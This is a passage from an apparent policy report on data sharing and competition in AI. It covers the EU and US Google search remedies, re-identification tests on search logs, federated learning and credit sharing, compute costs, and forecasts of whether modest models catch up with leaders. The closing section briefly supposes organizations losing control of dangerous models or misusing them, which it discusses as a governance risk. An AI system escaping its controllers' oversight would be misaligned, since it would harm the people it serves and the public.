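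*Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a related complaint from DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that hopes to receive the data. Its policy manager, Aurélien Mähl, objects that outside auditors will check recipients but not Google's own figures on costs and filtering. The Commission may still audit Google's costs, and Google must tell recipients every quarter how many queries each filter removed, but much depends on how closely the Commission checks Google.

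### The American order

The US case began with illegal conduct, not a general duty to share data. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default search engine. Mähl cites evidence from the trial that, of 3.7 million distinct phrases searched on Google or Bing in one week, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4 percent only on Bing. About 3 percent appeared on both, so Google received about 14 times as many distinct phrases as Bing.

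In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to supply qualified competitors, at marginal cost, with some of its search index and user-interaction data, but no advertising data. He also banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome and Gemini. But he did not make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying Apple and others for default placement.

Both sides have appealed:

- **Google** wants the monopoly ruling overturned. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its central argument, that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws".
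- **Antitrust enforcers** want the appeals court to uphold that ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).
- **State enforcers** want a ban on paying to be the default on phones. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, they warn that Google could otherwise buy future defaults with the proceeds of its illegal conduct.

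The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Even if it does, a ruling is unlikely before 2027. The two sides also disagree about what the existing order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that enforcers are demanding measures that go beyond the order.

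### Google's privacy objection

Google says the European order will expose people's most private questions. Nick Fox, a senior vice-president, says that people ask Google things they would not ask their spouse or doctor, and that hackers could steal the records once they leave Google's data centres. In April 2026 the company said its security team took less than two hours to link queries to named users under the draft rules, and matched some of them to details such as pregnancy.

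The Commission says that figure leaves out most of the work. Google used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power over at least two months. The testers already knew the dataset and faced none of the contractual safeguards. They presented hand-picked cases and did not show that an attacker could find a chosen person or identify users in large numbers. The Commission also raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000 after publishing the draft. These are good replies to the claim that users are easy to identify from the data, but even a hand-picked case may expose a real person.

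The Commission's experts tested whether an attacker could work out which searches came from the same person. Journalists used such links to identify people in search logs that AOL released in 2006. The logs replaced names with numbers, but each user kept the same number throughout, so one person's searches formed a profile.

In a group of 1,000 queries, attempts to link searches on similar topics succeeded as little as 10 percent of the time, and attempts to link unrelated searches did hardly better than guessing. Attempts to link nearly identical searches succeeded about 50 percent of the time even in a group of 5,000, though the experts' report had mistakenly put that figure at 20 percent. Linking two almost identical searches reveals little, so the results for unrelated searches matter more for privacy. Better language models may make such attacks easier, and the Commission can revise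 the rules if they do.

The order gives less protection to people named in search queries than to the people who search. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, stressed in comments on the draft that the anonymization covers only the people who search. Other people named in queries keep their ordinary rights under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. Talus also urged the Commission to monitor the results closely. According to the Wolters Kluwer analysis, it is doubtful that the method meets the GDPR's standard of anonymity, because only one person may ever have typed a particular query, even if all its words are common.

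Both sides have a stake in the argument. DuckDuckGo would receive the data, and Google confirmed that it had paid several participants in the Commission's public consultation.

### How much rivals would gain

Critics of data sharing can point to the Bing estimates, in which sharing Google's click data barely changes market shares. Click data also can't show what earlier users chose after a query nobody has made before, and PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* cites Google's figure that 15 percent of each day's queries are new. For these queries, a search engine has to learn from similar ones, and in the Bing study that kind of learning added little.

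The Cliqz experiment suggests that the case for sharing is stronger for small search engines. In its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute expects the European measures to lower barriers that come from scale, and recommends them as a model for other countries.

Shared data could also help rivals in a way that neither experiment measured. Many large websites admit only a few crawlers, and nearly all of these sites admit Google's. A rival could use Google's records to find pages that people open but its own index lacks, then concentrate on getting those. The Cliqz experiment kept the index fixed, so it could not measure this benefit.

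However, the entry requirements exclude some of the companies that need the data most. A new search engine with 5,000 users and little funding gets no data, however good its technology. The Commission concedes this but suggests that recipients may pass on the benefit by selling better search results to smaller engines. But a recipient has little reason to help a company that could become a competitor.

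The Commission must evaluate its order within two years of adopting it. The Commission could learn a great deal by asking a few recipients to ignore Google's data for a random share of searches and comparing the results. The Chinese experiment with search suggestions used much the same design.

### Too narrow for AI

Other critics think the remedies do too little. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the US judges who ruled against Google in two cases, over search and advertising technology, let it keep the means it had used to shut out competitors. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

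The largest gap in Europe's data-sharing requirements is Gemini. Google must share data from the AI answers in its search results and from the first query of each session in AI Mode, its conversational form of search. The Commission also regards Gemini as a way of using Google Search, but has postponed deciding how Google should share Gemini's data. If people move from the search box to Gemini, the shared data will cover less and less of what they ask.

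The Commission's defence is partly legal. The DMA provision covers search data, and Google already disputes that it extends to chatbots. An order to share whole conversations, or to let rivals train frontier models on the data, would probably be harder to defend in court. It would also expose much more about each user, since a conversation with an assistant can run to many pages.

### Mergers, exclusive licences, portability and public data

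Competition authorities can also act before one company gains control of important data. When Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, US and European authorities made the companies sell copies of several financial databases. Because data are non-rival, the merged company could keep using the originals. In 2020 the European Commission approved Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit after Google promised not to use health data from Fitbit's European users for advertising for at least ten years.

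Merger review may be more useful for AI than rules on licences, because two of the three exclusive data deals mentioned earlier were purchases of a company or of a large stake. But merger rules focus mainly on changes of control, so a minority stake, such as Meta's 49 percent of Scale AI, may escape a full review even if it makes other customers leave.

A general ban on exclusive licences would change little, because most licences are already non-exclusive. It could also do harm, since some companies may pay for new data only if rivals cannot use the data. Limits on exclusivity make more sense where nobody could create a substitute, as with a country's health records.

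Data portability lets users take their own records to another service. The GDPR gives people this right for data they have provided, and the DMA requires the largest platforms to offer continuous access. In June 2026 the UK's competition authority required Google to let users send their search data to approved companies, such as rewards platforms.

Data portability mainly addresses within-user learning. It could make it easier for someone to leave an assistant by letting them move its memories of past projects to a competitor. But it gives the competitor little data about anyone else. A rival that needed a tenth of the leader's records would have to persuade about a tenth of the leader's users to transfer theirs, and the search experiment found that many people never even change a default.

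Governments can also pay for data that everyone may use. Companies and universities already use public databases of protein structures. The European Health Data Space, an EU law that took effect in 2025, will let approved users analyse health records inside secure computing systems, with most of these rules applying from 2029. The Dutch health study used a similar arrangement. Public money could also help in robotics, where a newcomer's main problem is paying for recordings.

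### Which remedy fits which advantage

A sharing order helps only if missing data are what holds rivals back. The evidence points to different remedies in different cases:

| What gives the leader its advantage | Remedy that fits | Remedy that would do little |
|---|---|---|
| A stock of data whose returns flatten early | A one-off sample or temporary access | Permanent sharing of everything |
| Data on rare cases | Detailed sharing, a federation or a public dataset | Sharing only common records |
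| Defaults and habit | Trial periods, choice screens and limits on default payments | Sharing data with an established rival |
| Computing power | Public computing centres and fair access to cloud services | Sharing data |

When returns flatten early, a new company needs a modest amount of data to get started, and its own users can then supply the rest. Amazon's sales forecasts are an example. A few years of history brought most of the gain, so the leader's advantage would shrink without any intervention. The five-year limit in the European order fits this case well.

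Whether data sharing works depends largely on the privacy rules, as Google's first dataset showed. If rare records are too sensitive to share, as they are for unusual diseases, a federation or a secure public system is better than a shared dataset that leaves them out.

In simulations of the US search market, a choice screen alone reduced Google's share only slightly, while a two-week trial of Bing before the choice reduced it much more. Neither the European nor the American order requires such a trial. A ban on default payments might also achieve little if phone makers kept Google as the default without being paid.

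An order to share text would barely help a laboratory that cannot afford the chips to train on it, because licences for text already cost far less than the chips.

Web search combines the second and third cases. Small search engines lack data on rare queries, while Bing's main problem is that too few people have tried it. Frontier models look closest to the fourth case, though the records of how people use them are an exception.

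Nobody outside the companies knows how much records of users' conversations improve a model, so it is too early to say whether ordering developers to share them would justify the loss of privacy. Regulators can find out because they can demand internal test results. The Commission sent Google 32 formal requests for information in the search case, and it could ask the makers of AI assistants how their models perform with and without users' conversations.

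## Who holds power when data are combined without one owner

Regulators can order a company to share its data, but a federation needs members who want to join. Even if a federation succeeds, who decides what happens to the finished model remains an open question.

### Why data holders stay out

If all ten of the equal holders from earlier join, with β at 0.37, the data-dependent error falls to 43 percent of what each has alone. If only nine join and then publish their model, the tenth gets 44 percent without contributing any data. Joining would lower its error by less than two more percentage points, but would take staff time and legal work and carry some risk of a leak. Every holder can reason this way, and if they all decide to free ride, as economists call it, everyone stays at 100 percent.

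Giving the model only to members limits free-riding, but a member can still free-ride by training on its least valuable records. Someone also has to decide who counts as a member, and that gives them control over who can use the model.

Competitors have another reason not to federate. Firms A and B, with error rates of 5.0 and 5.3 percent, split the market 53 to 47 when customers responded weakly to accuracy. If they federate and both reach 4.6 percent, A's share falls to 50 percent, so A avoids losing sales only if better products enlarge the market by at least 6 percent. If every customer picks the more accurate product, A's share falls from 100 to 50 percent, and the market would have to double to make up the loss. This probably explains why hospitals in different cities federate and leading search engines do not.

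### Dividing the credit

Members will also want to know what each of them contributed, especially if the model earns money. The best-known way to measure this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It averages how much a member adds on joining, across every order in which the members could have joined.

Suppose hospitals A and B treat similar patients, while C is smaller but sees diseases the others don't. The table shows how much each combination of their data improves on a public model:

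| Data used | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A or B alone | 12 points |
| C alone | 6 points |
| A and B | 15 points |
| C with either A or B | 18 points |
| All three | 21 points |

Hospitals A, B and C can join in six different orders, and a hospital's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds across them. A adds 12 points when it joins before B and 3 when it joins after B. Each happens in half of the orders, so A's Shapley value is 7.5, and B's is the same. C always adds 6 points, so its value is 6. The three values sum to 21. If the model earns $2.1 million in licence fees and the hospitals split them in proportion to their Shapley values, A and B get $750,000 each and C gets $600,000.

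A simpler method is to remove one hospital at a time and measure the loss. It credits A and B with only 3 points each, because each can stand in for the other, and leaves 9 of the 21 points unassigned.

The Shapley value is hard to calculate, though. An exact calculation needs a model for every combination of members, which means 7 models for three hospitals, 1,023 for ten and more than 10^21 for the 71 sites in the brain-tumour federation. Large federations would have to estimate it from a sample of the orders in which members could join. Secure aggregation makes this harder because it hides individual members' updates from the coordinator.

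Members can also cheat. If A enters the same records under two names, its combined credit rises from 7.5 to 9 points and B's falls to 6. Credit also depends on the test cases. If whoever chooses them leaves out the rare diseases in C's records, C earns nothing.

A fair division also does not guarantee that contributors will stay in the pool. If A could license its own 12-point model for more than $750,000, it would do better alone.

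### What has kept federations together

The published record is short and probably flattering, since projects that collapse before training seldom produce a paper.

The best example of rivals cooperating is MELLODDY, a project of ten drug companies. Each company could keep its laboratory tests secret, and a European public-private partnership paid part of the cost.

The hospital federations had an easier task. Each trained one model for one study, so its members did not need a lasting agreement about money.

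Covenant-72B relied on payments and automatic checks instead of trust. This attracted strangers, but the model's own team did not stay on the network for long.

TradeLens, a platform for sharing shipping records, shows what can happen when a competitor is in charge. It faced the same participation problem as federated learning, though it did not use that method. The shipping company Maersk launched it with IBM in 2018, and rivals objected to putting their records on a platform that Maersk partly owned. Several large rivals still joined in 2019. In 2022 Maersk and IBM announced that they would close TradeLens, saying they had not achieved the industry-wide cooperation it needed. Maersk's ownership is a plausible reason for that shortfall, though not necessarily the main one.

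### What the coordinator controls

A coordinator typically chooses the starting model, the test cases and the members, and often decides who may run or copy the finished model. OpenMined, a community that builds privacy software, objects in *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) that federated learning protects data during training but then hands the combined model to a central party. For instance, millions of people's typing has improved Google's phone keyboard, but none of them has a say in how Google uses the models.

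| Coordinator | Example | Advantage | Main risk to contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Eli Lilly's TuneLab | It can pay the initial costs and decide quickly | It can change the terms or use the model to compete with them |
| Member-owned body | Swift, which the banks that use it own | Members can replace the management | Large members dominate, or decisions stall |
| State | The Dutch statistics office | It can require participation, which ends free riding | The same state also taxes and polices people |

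A member-owned body still has to decide how its members vote. If the EXAM project had given out votes in proportion to the number of cases, one institution would have had 125 times as many votes as another. If each institution had one vote, those with hardly any data could decide what happens to everyone else's data.

Governments can also intervene in member-owned data systems. In March 2022, the European Union ordered Swift, which is owned by its member institutions, to disconnect seven Russian banks. State-run data systems depend on public trust. In 2016, England's health service closed care.data, a plan to collect family doctors' records centrally, after widespread objections about who could use them.

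The best protection for members is probably the right to leave with a copy of the model, because they could then appoint another coordinator. However, each copy they take adds one more model that nobody else can control.

### Trask's proposal for continuing control

Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined, wants contributors to keep control after training. IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay from a US think tank, sets out his idea of attribution-based control. An AI system must meet two conditions:

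- Data owners can decide which of its answers their data support.
- Users can decide which sources contribute to the answers they receive.

Owners could then earn something like a musician's royalty each time their data helped. Under the essay's proposal, the US government would fund the work the way it funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

Ordinary training makes such control impossible because it adds contributions together. OpenMined gives the example that 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 both make 7, so nobody can work back from 7 to the original numbers. The proposal keeps sources apart, either in separate modules or in databases that the model uses when it answers. Encryption and secure hardware would let each owner enforce its choices.

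FlexOlmo's removable modules meet part of this standard. Shi and colleagues suggest that an operator could switch modules on or off for each user, so that only authorized engineers get answers based on a company's private code. A data owner could also apply differential privacy to its own module without involving the others. But the operator of the merged model controls the switches, so data owners have to trust the operator.

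OpenMined concedes that the proposal rests on three untested assumptions, including that a network can separate common knowledge, such as grammar, from facts that belong to one source. OpenMined cites RETRO, a model that looked up text in a database and matched GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. RETRO is good evidence that a model can keep knowledge outside its parameters, but its database did not belong to many owners who could each refuse a request.

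The promised quantity of data is also doubtful. The "million times" figure includes every kind of digital file. For text alone, OpenMined estimates that people write about 55 quadrillion tokens a year, roughly 3,000 times what the open-weight model Qwen2.5 was trained on. Most people would never release their private messages. IFP itself notes that using 10 to 100 times more data takes 10 to 100 times more computing power.

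Royalties might be tiny. Suppose a service earns one cent per answer and pays a fifth of that to its sources. An owner responsible for a thousandth of each answer would earn a dollar after 500,000 answers.

Someone would also have to run the network and own the part of the model that handles grammar and reasoning. In the federations above, hospitals can control all the data while the coordinator decides how to use the result. This counts against Trask's argument, quoted by OpenMined, that whoever controls the training data decides how a model behaves. Trask also has an interest in the idea. He leads OpenMined and works at DeepMind, according to his GovAI profile, *Andrew Trask*.

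### Bargaining as a group

Contributors could instead rely on contracts. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that competition drives the price of information toward zero because copying it costs almost nothing. Companies that can process information at scale then capture most of its value, and people have less reason to produce more of it. OpenMined's *What Is “Network Sourced” AI?* argues similarly against letting a few models absorb everything.

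Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and other producers to form organizations that negotiate with AI developers over payment and permitted uses. They also ask governments to clarify that such groups do not break antitrust law, which normally forbids sellers from setting terms together.

Diminishing returns give holders more leverage as a group than they have separately. In the ten-holder example, one holder that withdraws from the full pool raises the error by 1.7 points. Five times that is 8.5 points, but five holders that withdraw together raise the error by 12.5 points. But a group that covers only a small part of the supply has little leverage, and a holder outside the group can again free ride by selling to the developer while the group strikes.

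### Computing power and talent

Korinek and Vipra (2024) treat data as only one of the three main inputs. A developer pays a large fixed cost to pretrain a model, a smaller one to adapt it to each field, and relatively little each time someone uses it. A firm with more customers can spread the fixed costs more widely.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. They report that spending on leading models had grown about 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, a comparable run in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion.

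A second method gives a similar figure. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that a gigawatt-scale data centre, which could train a model using 3 × 10^27 operations, would cost about $30 billion. If the data centre lasts four years and the training run takes 100 days, the run's share of that cost is about $2 billion. The table therefore gives $2–4 billion for the largest runs, a rough estimate that excludes salaries and failed experiments.

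| Input | Korinek and Vipra's figures | More recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | $130 million for one training run (2023) | Roughly $2–4 billion for the largest runs (2026) |
| Data | 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers | About $150 million a year for four large text deals |
| Talent | 73% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022, up from 21% in 2004 | OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek |

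The four text deals cost less than a tenth as much as one of the largest training runs.

Rising fixed costs reduce the number of developers a market can support. Suppose customers pay $20 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each frontier developer must spend $4 billion a year on new models. At most five developers can survive. If that spending triples while the surplus only doubles, the number falls to three. Korinek and Vipra did not know whether the spending or the surplus would grow faster.

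Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop in intelligence, in which a laboratory with a better internal model can use it to build the next one sooner. In 2024, such models mostly helped with programming. Leading developers now also have their models do a growing share of their research, so this loop may matter more than the user-data loop, which Korinek and Vipra never considered the main source of improvement.

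### What a data-rich federation could build

A federation without much computing power can still adapt a model that someone else has trained. Suppose a group of hospitals trains a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model further on 10 billion tokens of medical text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 1.9 × 10^21 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 1,300 hours, which costs around $4,000 at $3 an hour. Preparing the records and negotiating the contracts would cost far more.

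The resulting model could be better than any frontier model at tasks that depend on those records, unless privacy protection removes too much of the gain. Its general ability would start at the level of open-weight models, some months behind the leaders. The hospitals would also depend on developers continuing to release open-weight models.

Rich members could buy computing power together. Ten drug companies could fund one of the largest training runs for $200–400 million each, and the biggest already spend more than $10 billion a year on research. Hospitals could not afford this, but they might offer a developer access to their data in return for computing power. The developer would probably know better than the hospitals what the data were worth.

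### The forecast that modest models catch up

Researchers at MIT expect the high cost of the frontier to matter less over time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). They use a scaling law in which C is the effective amount of computing power:

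loss = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

These formulas give the following values for the part of the loss above the floor of 1.7:

| Years | Leader's budget | Leader's loss above the floor | Meek model's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

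The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget in the last row is about as large as the world economy. Leaders' actual spending has grown much faster than the formula assumes. If the formula starts in 2017, when Gundlach and colleagues judge that $1,000 could train a leading model, it gives the leader a budget of about $2 million in 2023, far below the $130 million for Gemini Ultra. But faster spending makes little difference to the gap in the long run. No budget can push the leader's loss below the floor, so the gap can never be larger than the distance between the meek model's loss and that floor.

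The forecast depends on both developers training on the same kind of data. If the leader has useful records that nobody else can get, the meek model may have a higher loss floor and never catch up. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which now play a large part in training.

Their own evidence is mixed. On a broad knowledge test, the gap to the best model narrowed among models that cost $0.50–1 per million tokens to use, but it seemed constant or growing when they compared models by size.

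### When a small gap in errors is a large gap in ability

The MIT group has since qualified its forecast. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that convergence depends on what people value. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. The table shows how long a task each model can complete half the time, before and after both cut their errors tenfold:

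| | Leader's errors per step | Meek model's errors per step | Leader's task length | Meek model's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1% | 1% | 693 steps | 69 steps |
| After | 0.01% | 0.1% | 6,931 steps | 693 steps |

The gap between the two models in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, while the gap in task length grows from 624 to 6,238 steps. The models will therefore soon seem equally good to someone who checks every step, but not to someone who wants to hand over a whole project.

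Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on measures with an upper limit, such as a test score. On measures without a limit, it closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Where only rank counts, as in a contract that goes to the best model, the leader can keep winning no matter how small its lead is.

### Why needing less data may help large firms

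Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked what would happen if AI needed less data. Many people expect this to help small firms. Tucker and colleagues agree that more firms could then reach any given level of performance, which they call the access effect. But firms with large datasets improve as well (the performance effect), and may profit more from it for several reasons:

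- **Complements.** An improvement that raises revenue by 5 percent is worth $50 million to a firm with $1 billion in sales and $50,000 to one with $1 million. Large datasets often belong to firms that also have many customers and products.
- **Thresholds.** If a self-driving car must reach a certain standard before anyone will buy it, better methods may lift only the leader over the line.
- **Ceilings.** Going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability looks like a small step, but it raises the expected number of tasks before the first error from 99 to 999.
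- **Winner-take-all markets.** If everyone improves and the ranking stays the same, the winner does too.

The argument assumes that all firms can use the better methods and keep the datasets they have. It has little bearing on a small firm that builds a new kind of product.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of each forecast. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months and have not clearly fallen further behind in general capability, so capability does spread. But the developers of open-weight models keep raising their budgets, so this does not test whether a fixed budget is enough. The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every six months, a model three months behind can always do tasks about 71 percent as long as the leader's. The gap is then about 3 hours when the leader can do 10-hour tasks, and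 about 29 hours when it can do 100-hour tasks.

Covenant-72B is closer to a test of what can be done with modest means, and the result is discouraging. It matched Llama 2 70B almost three years later, using a little over half as much computing power. If algorithms had improved as fast as Gundlach and colleagues assume, about a sixteenth of Llama 2 70B's computing power would have been enough. Training over the internet probably explains some of the difference.

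Customers have spread across providers less than capability has, since three assistants still account for most of the time people spend in AI assistant apps. Gemini's rise also fits the point about complements, because Google already had the users. On present evidence, Tucker and colleagues better explain who earns the money, while the MIT group better explains who can eventually get today's abilities.

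### Is it safer to have many controllers or few?

Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI could do any cognitive work, concentration in the AI market would give a few firms social and political power as well as profits. When several independent organizations have comparable systems, customers and governments can switch between them, so no single organization can set the terms for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a period when a few organizations lead gives them time to gather power. It also gives them time to develop safety procedures before everyone has similar models.

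Wide access makes misuse more likely. If each organization with a dangerous model independently has a 1 percent chance a year of misusing it or losing control of it, the yearly chance that at least one does so is 1 percent with one organization, 10 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. However, if only one organization controls such a model and misuses it, others may be unable to resist.

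The number of controllers matters more for some harms than for others. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that much of the danger of a model helping someone make a biological weapon may come once the model passes a fixed threshold. Modest models will eventually pass it too, so restricting chips delays the danger but does not prevent it. Computer security is less clear-cut because, as Tucker and colleagues note, defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws. The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders adopt the tools faster.

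Competition may also lead developers who fear falling behind to cut corners on safety. Korinek and Vipra conclude that if AI became seriously dangerous, governments would have to give up some competition to keep people safe.

Oversight is easiest when training happens in a few large data centres. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for regulating AI rely on this, and that training over the internet limits the size of the models such rules can reach. A federation of known hospitals under contract is much easier to supervise than a network of anonymous volunteers, but rules based on computing power would miss small projects of either kind. The hospitals' $4,000 training run uses about 1/50,000 of the 10^26 operations that Gundlach and colleagues cite as the threshold for the United States.
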